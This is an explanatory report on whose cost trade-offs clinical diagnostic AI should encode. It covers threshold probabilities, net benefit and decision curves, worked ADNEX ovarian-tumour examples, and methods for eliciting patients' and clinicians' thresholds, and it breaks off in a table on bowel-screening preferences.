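# Whose cost trade-offs clinical AI should encode, and at what stage they should enter

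## How a diagnostic recommendation depends on the cost of errors

A diagnostic AI system is software that uses a patient's data, such as a scan, blood results or a medical history, to estimate whether the patient has a particular disease. Like any medical test, it can miss a disease or raise a false alarm. Reducing one kind of error in a given system usually increases the other, so whoever turns its estimate into advice ("operate", "refer", "send home") has to decide how many more false alarms to accept for each additional case detected. Patients, doctors and hospitals give different answers. The dispute is about whose answer the software should use, and whether to set it during training, when a hospital installs the tool, or when doctor and patient meet.

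Most diagnostic classifiers, the programs that sort patients into those with a disease and those without, produce a number rather than a yes or no. In *Computer-Aided Detection or Artificial Intelligence for Chest X-Ray*, a review for Malaysia's health ministry, Md Fuzi describes software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Most of these products give a score from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, and a score above a chosen cut-off can trigger referral for further tests. A patient whose X-ray scores 50 out of 100 would be sent for tests if the cut-off were 40, but sent home if it were 60.

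A score of 50 does not necessarily mean a 50% chance of tuberculosis. Other models output a probability, which is easier to reason about. One of them, ADNEX, is used before surgery to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, from nine predictors including the patient's age, the tumour's diameter and the blood marker CA125. ADNEX is a good running example because researchers have published both its error rates and a set of costs for its errors.

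### The four outcomes

Once a cut-off is in place, every patient falls into one of four groups. A true positive has the disease and the tool flags her. A false positive does not have the disease and the tool flags her anyway. A false negative has the disease and the tool does not flag her, and a true negative has no disease and no flag. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, report how ADNEX performs when the cut-off is a 10% risk of cancer. At those rates 1,000 women with an ovarian tumour would divide roughly like this:

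| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk 10% or more) | 398 true positives | 177 false positives | 575 |
| Not flagged (risk under 10%) | 12 false negatives | 413 true negatives | 425 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, here 398 of 410, or 97%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here 413 of 590, or 70%. Prevalence is the share of the whole group that has the disease, here 41%, which is very high because these women already had a tumour that a surgeon might remove. Prevalence strongly affects how likely a flagged patient is to have the disease. Among 1,000 women of whom only 50 had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 285 false positives and 49 true positives.

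Wynants and colleagues argue that a model has no single sensitivity, because sensitivity depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 6%, ADNEX had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 61%; with a cut-off of 50%, it had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 90%. A tool's operating point is its cut-off together with the resulting sensitivity and specificity, and it can vary between centres even when the cut-off is fixed. In *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models*, Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2025) pooled eight studies of women who had surgery. The 10% cut-off gave an average sensitivity of 93% and specificity of 77%, but the plausible range of specificity for a new centre ran from 46% to 92%, so a hospital that adopts this usual cut-off does not yet know how many false alarms to expect.

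Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, then of 100 patients to whom it gives a risk of 30%, about 30 have the disease. A model can rank patients well, with the sick generally above the healthy, and still overestimate everyone's risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that ranked people almost equally well. At the traditional cut-off of 20%, the well-calibrated model, QRISK2-2011, would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, would select 206. The overestimation meant that men assessed with NICE Framingham effectively faced a treatment threshold below 20%, which nobody had chosen.

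### The threshold probability

How high should the risk be before it makes sense to act? Suppose that there are only two options, to act or not to act, and that each of the four outcomes has a cost, C, in whatever unit measures how bad it is. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Acting produces a true positive with probability *p* and a false positive with probability 1 − *p*. Not acting produces a false negative or a true negative with the same probabilities. The expected costs are therefore:

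cost of acting = *p* × C(true positive) + (1 − *p*) × C(false positive)

cost of not acting = *p* × C(false negative) + (1 − *p*) × C(true negative)

When the disease is very unlikely, the false positives dominate and not acting is cheaper. When it is very likely, acting is cheaper. Somewhere between lies a probability *t* at which the two costs are equal. Setting them equal and collecting terms gives:

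*t* × [C(false negative) − C(true positive)] = (1 − *t*) × [C(false positive) − C(true negative)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit of acting on someone who has the disease; call it B. The bracket on the right is the harm of acting on someone who does not; call it H. Solving for *t*:

*t* = H / (H + B) = 1 / (1 + W), where W = B / H

*W* is the cost ratio, the number of false positives a person would accept to gain one more true positive. That person's threshold probability, *t*, is the lowest probability of disease at which they would choose to act. The recommendation depends on the costs only through *W*, so it does not change if all four costs are multiplied by ten or if the same amount is added to the costs of both outcomes for sick patients.

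*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* traces this rule to a 1975 article by the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Their later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of ordering another test first, which splits the single threshold in two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold and treats at once above the upper one, so the test is worth doing only between them. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the rule as a standard for judging language models.

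It has had less success at the bedside. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the need to put numbers on all four costs in advance. They propose starting instead from the patient's probability, *p*, and calculating how large the cost ratio would have to be to justify acting, which is (1 − *p*) / *p*. In their example, a healthy woman of 40 has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms. Her chance of developing a symptomatic infection is about 6%, so antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat is at least 16 times as bad as treating needlessly. A clinician can judge that without putting a number on the harm of an infection. Nixon and colleagues think failing to treat is worse, but nowhere near 16 times worse, so they would wait.

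A cut-off already in use also implies a judgement about how bad each error is. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, consider a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, whether or not he thinks of it that way. Net benefit, a measure of a model's practical value, uses the same odds to weight false positives. A man who would have a biopsy only at a risk of 50% or more would be treating the two errors as equally bad, and Vickers and colleagues doubt that many men would do so.

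The formula assumes two states of health, two courses of action, and costs that do not depend on the probability. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out in *The threshold model revisited* that the last assumption fails when the "disease" is the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot in someone who has had one. The classic formula then counts the clot twice, once as a probability and once as a cost. They instead treat the underlying condition as certain and compute a threshold for the event, which is the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events that treatment prevents. They also multiply the harm by a factor for how much a particular patient minds it relative to the disease. A patient who minds bleeding twice as much as a clot of equal severity has twice the threshold of a patient who minds them equally.

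### A worked example

For the ovarian tumours, Wynants and colleagues measure cost as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | 15 (some patients die or fall severely ill despite detection; treatment also does harm) | 5 (complications of surgery, such as bowel injury or a clot in the lung) |
| Do not operate | 95 (late diagnosis, and treatment outside a specialist cancer unit) | 0 (an ultrasound scan, which is very safe) |

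The benefit of operating on a woman who has cancer is 95 − 15 = 80, and the harm of operating on one who does not is 5 − 0 = 5. The cost ratio is therefore 80/5 = 16, and the probability of cancer above which operating is worthwhile is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. With these values, finding one more cancer justifies up to 16 unneeded operations.

The ratio of 16 to 1 holds only for women whose risk is right at the 6% cut-off, so it does not mean that 16 of every 17 operations would be unnecessary. Most of the women ADNEX would flag at that cut-off have risks far above 6%, so in every 1,000 women it would flag about 402 with cancer and 230 without.

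The unit also hides a judgement of its own, since it counts a death and a serious but treatable complication as one each. A woman who cared much more about dying than about a complication would want different numbers in the table, and so would one who dreaded surgery as such. Starting from the values above, the threshold moves as follows when a single cost changes:

| Change | Harm | Benefit | Cost ratio | Threshold |
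|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 80 | 16 | 5.9% |
| False positive costs 10 instead of 5 | 10 | 80 | 8 | 11.1% |
| False positive costs 20 instead of 5 | 20 | 80 | 4 | 20.0% |
| False negative costs 55 instead of 95 | 5 | 40 | 8 | 11.1% |
| True positive costs 55 instead of 15 | 5 | 40 | 8 | 11.1% |
| True negative costs 2 instead of 0 | 3 | 80 | 26.7 | 3.6% |

Some of these changes are matters of fact. A missed cancer has a lower cost if a repeat scan soon catches it, and a detected one has a higher cost if treatment works poorly. In both cases there is less to gain from operating early, so the threshold rises. Others depend on the health system. Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists are long, a false positive also delays care for someone who needs it, which is a reason to assign it a higher cost. The last row could describe a woman who would lie awake worrying about a tumour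 left in place. For her, even a correct decision not to operate has a cost, which lowers her threshold by more than a third.

Doctors disagree widely about the right threshold for ADNEX. An international consensus statement recommends 10%, which corresponds to nine false positives per true positive. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports discussions with clinicians from several countries in which reasonable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%, or from 19 false positives per true positive down to 1.5. With the benefit held at 80, a 40% threshold implies that a false positive costs 53, more than ten times the figure in the table. It seems unlikely that any surgeon thinks an unneeded operation is that harmful. More likely, the decision is different, because Van Calster and colleagues consider a choice between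 advanced and conservative surgery. A woman whose cancer the model misses would still have an operation, so the benefit at stake is probably well below 80. Barreñada and colleagues use the same 10% for yet another decision, referral to a cancer centre. A threshold that suits one use of a model may not suit another.

Researchers often try to avoid the question of costs by choosing the cut-off from the data, but this still sets a cost ratio implicitly. In the ADNEX data, the cut-off that gives the fewest total errors is 31%, which treats a missed cancer and an unneeded operation as equally bad. Compared with 6%, it would spare about 141 women in every 1,000 an unneeded operation and miss about 41 more cancers. On the costs above, the spared operations are worth 705 units and the missed cancers 3,280. Another popular method maximises the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one),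 and Van Calster and colleagues explain that it implicitly makes the prevalence the best threshold. Here that is 41%, which treats a missed cancer as about 1.4 times as bad as an unneeded operation, a ratio few patients or surgeons would accept if it were stated explicitly.

### Where the judgement enters, and who makes it

The cut-off is the most visible place for a cost judgement, but there are at least six:

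1. Labels. Someone decides which past patients count as having had the disease, and *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth* argues that a depression model trained only on clinicians' coded diagnoses favours the clinician's reading of symptoms over what patients report.
2. Training. Developers can make the algorithm treat one kind of error as worse than the other (with class weights, for instance), and Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, holds that the data alone cannot tell them by how much.
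3. Model selection. The measure that a team uses to choose between candidate models can favour one kind of error, as when the area under the precision-recall curve leaves true negatives out of account.
4. Cut-off. *Doctor's Orders*, on commercial chest X-ray software, recommends high cut-offs for confirming a diagnosis that is already likely and low ones for screening large populations.
5. Display. A screen can show a risk of 30% or only the words "low risk", and the second version keeps from the patient that 30 in 100 women like her have cancer.
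6. Bedside decision. Doctor and patient can follow the recommendation or overrule it, and if they see a calibrated risk they can apply a threshold of their own, though an emergency leaves little time for that.

Four parties can make these judgements. The developer controls the labels, the training and the choice of model, and often ships the product with a cut-off already set. The institution, such as a hospital or screening programme, can choose the cut-off to suit its staffing and bed capacity. The clinician decides how much weight to give a flag for a particular patient. The patient lives with the consequences of either error and may have had no say in the earlier choices.

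These roles overlap in practice. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a hospital programme in which the clinical team sees the number of alerts, the sensitivity and the share of alerts that are correct at several cut-offs, then chooses a cut-off based on both accuracy and workload. Clinicians there make an institutional decision. Some decisions also involve more than four parties. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a short but healthy 14-year-old boy who might take growth hormone. His doctor may weigh the rare side effects of two years of daily injections against little or no gain in height, while the boy may think even a chance of two centimetres is worth it. His parents, the insurer and the drug maker may each have a different view, and better data on how much he would grow would not by itself resolve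 the disagreement.

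## Net benefit and the loss from using another person's threshold

Disagreement about thresholds matters little if patients fare about equally well under any of them, and net benefit can be used to check whether they do. For ADNEX, some disagreements make almost no difference to patients, but with others a woman loses more from the use of another person's threshold than she gains from the model.

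### How net benefit works

*Decision curve analysis* (2006), by Vickers and Elkin, set out the method for comparing models by their clinical consequences without collecting data beyond the set used to test them. The method uses a single number, the threshold probability *t*, to represent the relative harms of false positives and false negatives.

Suppose that doctors act on every patient whose predicted risk is *t* or more. Each true positive gains B and each false positive loses H, the same benefit and harm that determine the threshold. Compared with acting on nobody, the total gain is B × true positives − H × false positives. Dividing by B and by the number of patients, *n*, gives a figure per patient in units of true positives. Since H/B equals *t*/(1 − *t*), the costs drop out:

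net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The same formula in terms of a model's published error rates is:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven cancers per 100 patients with no unnecessary biopsies. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, compare net benefit to an importer's profit. Someone who buys wine for €1 million and sells it for $1.5 million needs an exchange rate to work out the profit, which is $250,000 at $1.25 to the euro. In diagnosis, true positives are the income, false positives are the expenditure, and the odds at the threshold, *t*/(1 − *t*), are the exchange rate.

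In their medical example, 100 men have a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, and 25 of them have an aggressive tumour. A new marker is high in 72 of the 100, including 22 of the 25. A urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such tumour has a threshold of 10% and counts the harm of an unneeded biopsy as one ninth of the benefit of finding a tumour. At this threshold, biopsying all the men gives 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 net true positives per 100, and biopsying only the men with a high marker gives 22 − 50/9 = 16.4. Using the marker would spare 25 men without an aggressive tumour a biopsy but miss three tumours, so it would do slightly more harm than good. This can't be determined from the marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% alone. For a urologist with a threshold of 20%, who counts the harm of an unneeded biopsy as a quarter of the benefit of finding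 a tumour, the marker is clearly worth using, with 9.5 net true positives against 6.3 from biopsying all the men.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, along with two lines for comparison, one for acting on everyone and one for acting on no one (which is always zero). At each threshold, the highest line marks the best policy for people who have that threshold. In the prostate example, the lines for the marker and for biopsying everyone cross at a threshold of about 11%.

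### Why the threshold does two jobs

This calculation uses the threshold both to classify patients, counting those at or above it as positive, and to set the weight on false positives. Using the same number for both keeps the analysis consistent. Sending a man for a biopsy at a risk of 10% would be inconsistent with counting the harm of an unneeded biopsy as a quarter of the benefit of finding a cancer, because that weight corresponds to a threshold of 20%.

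*A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* (2021), from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, scores the outcomes of a prostate biopsy decision from 0 to 1: 1 for a healthy man who has no biopsy, 0.95 for a healthy man who has one, 0.8 for a cancer found and 0.35 for a cancer missed. The harm of an unneeded biopsy is therefore 0.05 and the benefit of a needed one is 0.45, so the right threshold for biopsy is a 10% risk of cancer. With a 25% cut-off, an established risk calculator does worse on these scores than biopsying everyone, but it has a higher net benefit because net benefit at that cut-off also weights errors as someone with a 25% threshold would.

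The comparison treats it as an advantage that decision curves prevent analysts from classifying patients at one threshold and weighting the errors at another. In a clinic, though, the same mismatch arises whenever a manufacturer or hospital sets the cut-off for a patient whose own threshold is different. A decision curve cannot show the patient's loss, because each point on it uses a single threshold both to classify patients and to weight the errors. Calculating the loss requires classifying patients at the manufacturer's or hospital's threshold and weighting the errors at the patient's.

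### What a mismatched cut-off costs

Wynants and colleagues published a prevalence of 41% and ADNEX's sensitivity and specificity at a series of cut-offs. This report applies the net benefit formula to those rounded figures for two hypothetical women. One has a threshold of 6%, which follows from the paper's table of costs, so she gives an unneeded operation one sixteenth the weight of a found cancer. The other has a threshold of 31%, so she gives it a weight of 31/69, or 0.45. A hospital that chose the cut-off with the fewest total errors in these data would also use 31%.

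| Policy | True positives per 100 women | False positives per 100 women | Net benefit per 100, own threshold 6% | Net benefit per 100, own threshold 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on everyone | 41.0 | 59.0 | 37.3 | 14.5 |
| Advice cut at 6% | 40.2 | 23.0 | 38.7 | 29.8 |
| Advice cut at 10% | 39.8 | 17.7 | 38.7 | 31.8 |
| Advice cut at 20% | 38.1 | 11.8 | 37.4 | 32.8 |
| Advice cut at 31% | 36.1 | 8.9 | 35.5 | 32.1 |
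| Advice cut at 50% | 31.2 | 5.9 | 30.8 | 28.5 |
| Operate on no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the woman with a 6% threshold, a 6% cut-off yields 40.2 − 23.0/16 = 38.7 net true positives per 100 women like her, while a 31% cut-off yields 36.1 − 8.9/16 = 35.5. Without a model, she would know only that 41 in 100 such women have cancer, and because 41% is far above her threshold, she would choose surgery. Operating on everyone yields 41 − 59/16 = 37.3, so she would do worse with a good model and the wrong cut-off than with no model. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, because even if the sensitivity at 31% were 90%, the top of its confidence interval, that cut-off would yield only 36.3.

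The woman with a 31% threshold also loses when the hospital uses the other, lower cut-off, but much less seriously. Her net benefit falls from 32.1 to 29.8, which is still about twice the 14.5 she would get if surgeons operated on everyone. She is more likely to have an unneeded operation, but ADNEX with the low cut-off still spares 36 of every 100 women from having one.

Both losses arise from the same 18 or so women in every 100, those whose predicted risk lies between 6% and 31%. The other 82 get the same advice either way. About four of the 18 have cancer, a share of 22%, so operating on the group is well worth it to someone with a 6% threshold and not worth it to someone with a 31% threshold. If *n* patients lie between two cut-offs and a share *q* of them have the disease, then the loss to a person with threshold *t* from using the wrong one is:

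loss = *n* × |*q* − *t*| / (1 − *t*)

This gives 3.2 per 100 for the first woman and 2.3 for the second. By the same formula, it matters less whose threshold the hospital uses when the model is better. If ADNEX gave nearly every woman a risk close to 0 or 100%, hardly anyone would lie between the two cut-offs, so switching thresholds would change very few decisions.

Small mismatches between a patient's threshold and the model's cut-off make very little difference. At the 10% cut-off that the international consensus statement recommends, ADNEX gives the woman with a 6% threshold the same net benefit, to within rounding, as it would at her own cut-off. At 20%, she does about as well as she would if surgeons operated on everyone. At 31%, she does worse than if surgeons operated on everyone, and so does any woman whose threshold is below about 9%, meaning that she would accept more than about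 ten unneeded operations to find one more cancer. It therefore seems unnecessary to measure each patient's threshold to the nearest percentage point. It would be enough to identify the patients whose thresholds are far from the cut-off.

In the table, the woman with a 31% threshold does better with advice based on a 20% cut-off than on a 31% cut-off, which could not happen if ADNEX were perfectly calibrated. About five women in 100 have predicted risks between those cut-offs, and around 41% of them have cancer, which is above her threshold. To make this kind of problem visible, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, suggest adding a line to the decision curve. This line, the upper envelope, shows the highest net benefit that any cut-off on the same scores could achieve at each threshold. The gap between the two lines is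 the net benefit that recalibration alone could add, here at least 0.7 per 100. How well a patient can apply her own threshold to a displayed risk therefore depends on how well the risk is calibrated near that threshold.

The figures depend on ADNEX being equally accurate for women with low and high thresholds, which may be false if, for instance, the women who most fear a missed cancer are also older. They also depend on everyone following the advice, but Vickers and colleagues mention an anxious doctor who recommends a biopsy despite a low predicted risk. A surgeon who did the same for the woman with a 6% threshold would reduce her loss from the cut-off.

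The figures also leave out any harm from the test itself. The 2016 paper's method for including it is to ask how many tests a doctor would do to find one case if the test were perfect. A doctor who would do at most 30 MRI scans to find one aggressive prostate cancer subtracts 1/30, or 3.3 per 100, from the model's net benefit. For the woman with a 6% threshold, ADNEX at its best cut-off has a net benefit 1.4 per 100 higher than operating on everyone. It is worth using for her if she would accept at least 70 ultrasound examinations and blood tests to find one cancer, and most people presumably would.

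### What a decision curve leaves open

A decision curve covers a range of thresholds, but it doesn't show whose they are or how many people have each. In practice the range usually comes from a doctor. The 2016 paper gives a urologist's reasons for a range of 5% to 20%. His own threshold is about 10%, and he can imagine colleagues doing biopsies at 6% or 7%. He rules out anything below 5% because that is roughly the prevalence of aggressive cancer among men of 70, and because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. He can imagine older men, or men who dislike medical procedures, waiting until their risk reaches 15%, but not many refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%.

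Patients do not take part in choosing the range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues argue that they don't need to, because a range already allows for differences between patients and the research question is only whether doctors should use the model. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) adds that a model with the highest net benefit across the whole range is the right one whatever an individual patient prefers.

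That is a good way to choose a model, but it doesn't settle which threshold to use. Suppose that a hospital adopts a model because it has the highest net benefit at every threshold from 5% to 20%, and then flags only the men above 20%. The result at 5% assumed that every man above 5% would be flagged, so it doesn't apply to this hospital. Some of its patients may now be worse off than if it had done a biopsy on everyone, as happened to the woman with a 6% threshold. The thresholds can't be taken from the curve either, because they have to be chosen first, by judging the harm of each error. The 2019 guide says that it is a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding to find the thresholds at which a model does best and then recommend treatment there.

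Two urologists could choose different threshold ranges, and for the prostate marker the choice would matter, because the marker is useless between 5% and 10% but helpful between 12% and 20%. According to the guide, some view about thresholds is unavoidable, because anyone who cannot judge whether a risk of 40% is high or low cannot use a prediction model for decisions at all. Rough limits are enough when one model has the highest net benefit across the whole range, but when the net benefit curves cross inside it, whoever sets the limits can decide the result of the comparison.

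Another complaint is that the formula omits the effect of treatment, but according to the guide the threshold already includes it, falling as treatment becomes more effective. In the guide's example, a drug prevents heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it, so the threshold is 10% if the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks and 5% if it prevents a fifth. A threshold therefore combines a belief about how well treatment works with a preference between outcomes. If a patient gives a threshold of 5% because she thinks the drug is twice as effective as it is, a doctor can correct that factual error without overriding her values.

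Many models also serve several decisions. British doctors use the cardiovascular model QRISK to decide on lifestyle advice, help with stopping smoking, statins, blood pressure drugs and how often to see a patient again. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026), in *The continuous net benefit*, point out that adding up the net benefits of these decisions makes no sense, because they are measured in different units. For statins, the unit is the benefit of giving a statin to someone who would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke. For a lifestyle programme, it is the benefit of enrolling that person. If the programme prevents half as many events as the statin, its net benefit should count half as much. The decision curve does not contain that ratio, so someone has to supply it.

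### Adding up over people who disagree

For a hospital, the hardest objection to decision curves is that they offer no single summary. When one model has the higher net benefit at some thresholds and a second model has it at others, the 2019 guide recommends concluding that the benefit is unproven or holds only for certain preferences. Researchers can stop at that conclusion, but a hospital that can buy only one model, or set only one cut-off, has to weigh some patients against others.

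Averaging net benefit according to how many patients have each threshold is not enough, because a threshold is a ratio and does not measure how much is at stake. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues show this with a hypothetical population split into two halves. In one half, neither treatment nor overtreatment matters much, and the threshold is 10%. The other half is frail, so a preventive drug could either save their lives or kill them, and their threshold is 11%. An average that counts the halves equally gives the trivial decisions as much weight as the grave ones.

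Suppose that a quarter of a hospital's patients have the 6% threshold of one ADNEX patient, three quarters have the 31% threshold of the other, and the hospital must choose one of these as its cut-off. The 31% cut-off loses less net benefit overall. It lowers net benefit by 3.2 per 100 patients in the first group, or 0.8 per 100 averaged over all patients, while the 6% cut-off lowers it by 2.3 per 100 in the second group, or 1.7 per 100 averaged over all patients. These losses are again calculated from Wynants and colleagues' figures.

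But net benefit counts a found cancer as one unit for everybody, which assumes that the women differ only in how much they mind an unneeded operation. If they instead mind the operation equally but differ in how much they would gain from having a cancer found, the natural unit is the unneeded operation. The first group's loss becomes 3.2 × 16, or about 51, and the second group's becomes 2.3 × 2.2, or about 5. The average loss across all patients is now about 13 with a cut-off of 31% and about 4 with a cut-off of 6%. The hospital should therefore choose the lower cut-off, even though the women's thresholds and the number of women with each threshold are unchanged.

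Computer scientists have their own version of the decision curve, which makes a third assumption. Cost curves plot a model's expected loss, where lower is better, against the relative cost of the two errors. Millard and colleagues compare decision curves with one type, the Brier curve, which also cuts the scores at the threshold that the costs imply. The two are so closely related that each can be calculated from the other:

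net benefit = prevalence − Brier loss / (2 × (1 − *t*))

At any one threshold, a decision curve and a Brier curve always favour the same model. Across thresholds they can disagree, because a decision curve holds the benefit of a true positive fixed, while a Brier curve holds fixed the sum of that benefit and the harm of a false positive. Millard and colleagues find that neither assumption fits most clinical cases. Older men, for example, may reasonably have a higher threshold for prostate biopsy because they have fewer years of life to gain and are more likely to have complications. The benefit is therefore not fixed, and the sum would stay constant only if the harm grew by exactly as much as the benefit shrank, which there is no particular reason to expect.

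*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for the constant sum. In prostate cancer screening, they suggest, patients may agree about the value of survival but disagree about living with the side effects of treatment. Suppose a missed cancer is a loss of 1 for everyone, and treatment is a loss of *c* whether or not the patient has cancer. Finding a cancer then gains 1 − *c* and treating a healthy man loses *c*, so the gain and loss sum to 1, and the threshold is *c*. A man who dreads the side effects gains less from a true positive and loses more from a false one, and a fixed benefit cannot represent the smaller gain. The argument assumes that treatment is equally burdensome for the sick and the healthy, and that a missed cancer is equally bad for everyone. Flores and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations.

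On those assumptions, the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 100%, weighted equally, is the Brier score. This is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected in 2017 that this average includes thresholds no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues accept the objection and average only over a plausible interval of thresholds. They move each prediction outside the interval to its nearest end, compute the mean squared error, subtract the error that perfect predictions would have after being moved in the same way, and divide by the width of the interval.

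Doctors can use models that predict breast cancer to decide whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen. An older standard sets the risk threshold for offering it at 1.66%, other sources use 2%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%. In a comparison of four such models, one had been tuned for decisions at around 2%. It had the worst Brier score over all thresholds, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others (lower is better). When the score covered only thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, the same model had the best result, at 0.000545 against 0.000662. A developer who chose by the ordinary Brier score would therefore have rejected the model best suited to decisions about tamoxifen.

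The interval in that example runs between published standards, so the score allows for disagreement among experts. It would represent women's preferences only if their thresholds lay in the same narrow band. Weighting the interval equally is a further choice, which Flores and colleagues defend as the least structured option for someone who knows only the limits. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by some of the same researchers, avoids the difficulty by fixing the costs and averaging over a range of prevalences. That suits a developer who knows how bad each error is but not which hospitals will use the tool. Flores, Smith and colleagues concede that different ways of describing uncertain costs agree perfectly at any single cost ratio but give different results once someone averages over cost ratios.

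Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues require more work from the analyst, who must state how much each threshold matters. Their continuous net benefit is a weighted average in which a threshold counts for more when many patients have it and when a lot is at stake for them. In a first version of the paper, Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024) used data from the Framingham Heart Study to compare a short cardiovascular model with a fuller one. They let the threshold for statins vary between patients, with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, assuming that statins work better for some people than for others. The fuller model was better by 0.7 true positives per 100 people, the same margin as when they gave every patient a threshold of 10%.

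The calculation behind that result compares two models, and for each it treats every patient according to his or her own threshold. It therefore leaves out the loss to a patient who is treated using a fixed cut-off far from his or her own threshold, so the result does not show that variation between patients is unimportant. To estimate that loss for a real clinic, someone would have to find out what thresholds its patients have and why they differ.

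## What patients, clinicians and the public will trade

Researchers mainly estimate people's thresholds by asking for a number, offering choices between imaginary tests, setting up gambles, or working backwards from past decisions. Patients and professionals give very different answers. But the same group of doctors can also give very different answers under two methods, so part of any elicited threshold may come from the method rather than the person.

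### Four ways to elicit a threshold

The simplest way to learn what trade-off a doctor would make is to ask her. A researcher can ask how high a patient's risk of cancer would have to be before she made a referral, or ask for the cost ratio, which is how many needless referrals she would accept to find one more cancer. Both questions work only if she has such a number in mind or can produce one on the spot. The second is also easy to misread, because the ratio applies only to patients right at her threshold. If she instead gives the number of false alarms per cancer she would like across all her referrals, she will understate the ratio.

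In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between two tests that differ in how many cases they find and how many false alarms they raise. The researcher increases the more sensitive test's false alarms until the person switches to the other test. At that point the extra cases are only just worth the extra false alarms, so dividing the extra false alarms by the extra cases gives the cost ratio. The method assumes that people weigh the two numbers against each other and would choose the same way if the test were real.

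The standard gamble puts a value on each outcome separately. An interviewer describes a state of health, such as life after a missed cancer, and offers a choice between living in that state for certain and taking a gamble that brings either full health or immediate death. If a man can't decide between them when the gamble carries a 5% chance of death, the state scores 0.95. The scores for all four outcomes then give a threshold by the usual formula. The method assumes that people can judge small probabilities and don't particularly dislike gambling, and it works badly when a harm is small. In the biopsy example from Memorial Sloan Kettering, having an unneeded biopsy scores 0.95, which in a standard gamble would mean that a healthy man would run a 5% risk of death to avoid it. If he would run only a 0.01% risk, the score would be 0.9999, and his threshold for biopsy would fall from 10% to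 0.02%.

Researchers can infer doctors' trade-offs from how they treat patients, which avoids asking them about imaginary choices. If doctors treat few patients at low predicted risk and most at high risk, researchers take the risk at which they treat half as the doctors' threshold. They have to assume that the doctors perceive roughly the risk the model calculates and are free to act on it. To compare doctors this way, they also have to assume that the doctors differ in what they value and not in how well they diagnose.

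### Patients and professionals on bowel screening

Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) made the most direct comparison of patients with professionals, in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*. They ran a discrete choice experiment on CT colonography, a scan for bowel cancer and polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer. After a positive scan, the patient has a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The participants were 75 patients over 55, who were at a London teaching hospital for reasons other than cancer, and 50 professionals who request, perform or interpret bowel imaging.

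The standard scan found 85% of cancers and had a specificity of 95%. An "enhanced" scan found 95% of cancers, which at a prevalence of 0.2% means one more cancer for every 5,000 people screened. Its specificity fell from one choice to the next, to as low as 10%. Participants saw each test as a picture of 5,000 coloured tally marks, one for each possible outcome. They learned that a false positive leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy, and that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. A second set of choices asked about polyps, with a prevalence of 25%. The enhanced scan found 90% of people with polyps, compared with 80% for the standard scan.

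| Median answer | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer: largest acceptable fall in specificity | 85 points | 25 points |
| Cancer: extra false positives per extra cancer | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| Cancer: threshold probability | 0.024% | 0.080% |
| Polyps: largest acceptable fall in specificity | 55 points | 15 points |
| Polyps: extra false positives per extra person with polyps | 16.5 | 4.5 |
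| Polyps: threshold probability | 5.7% | 18% |

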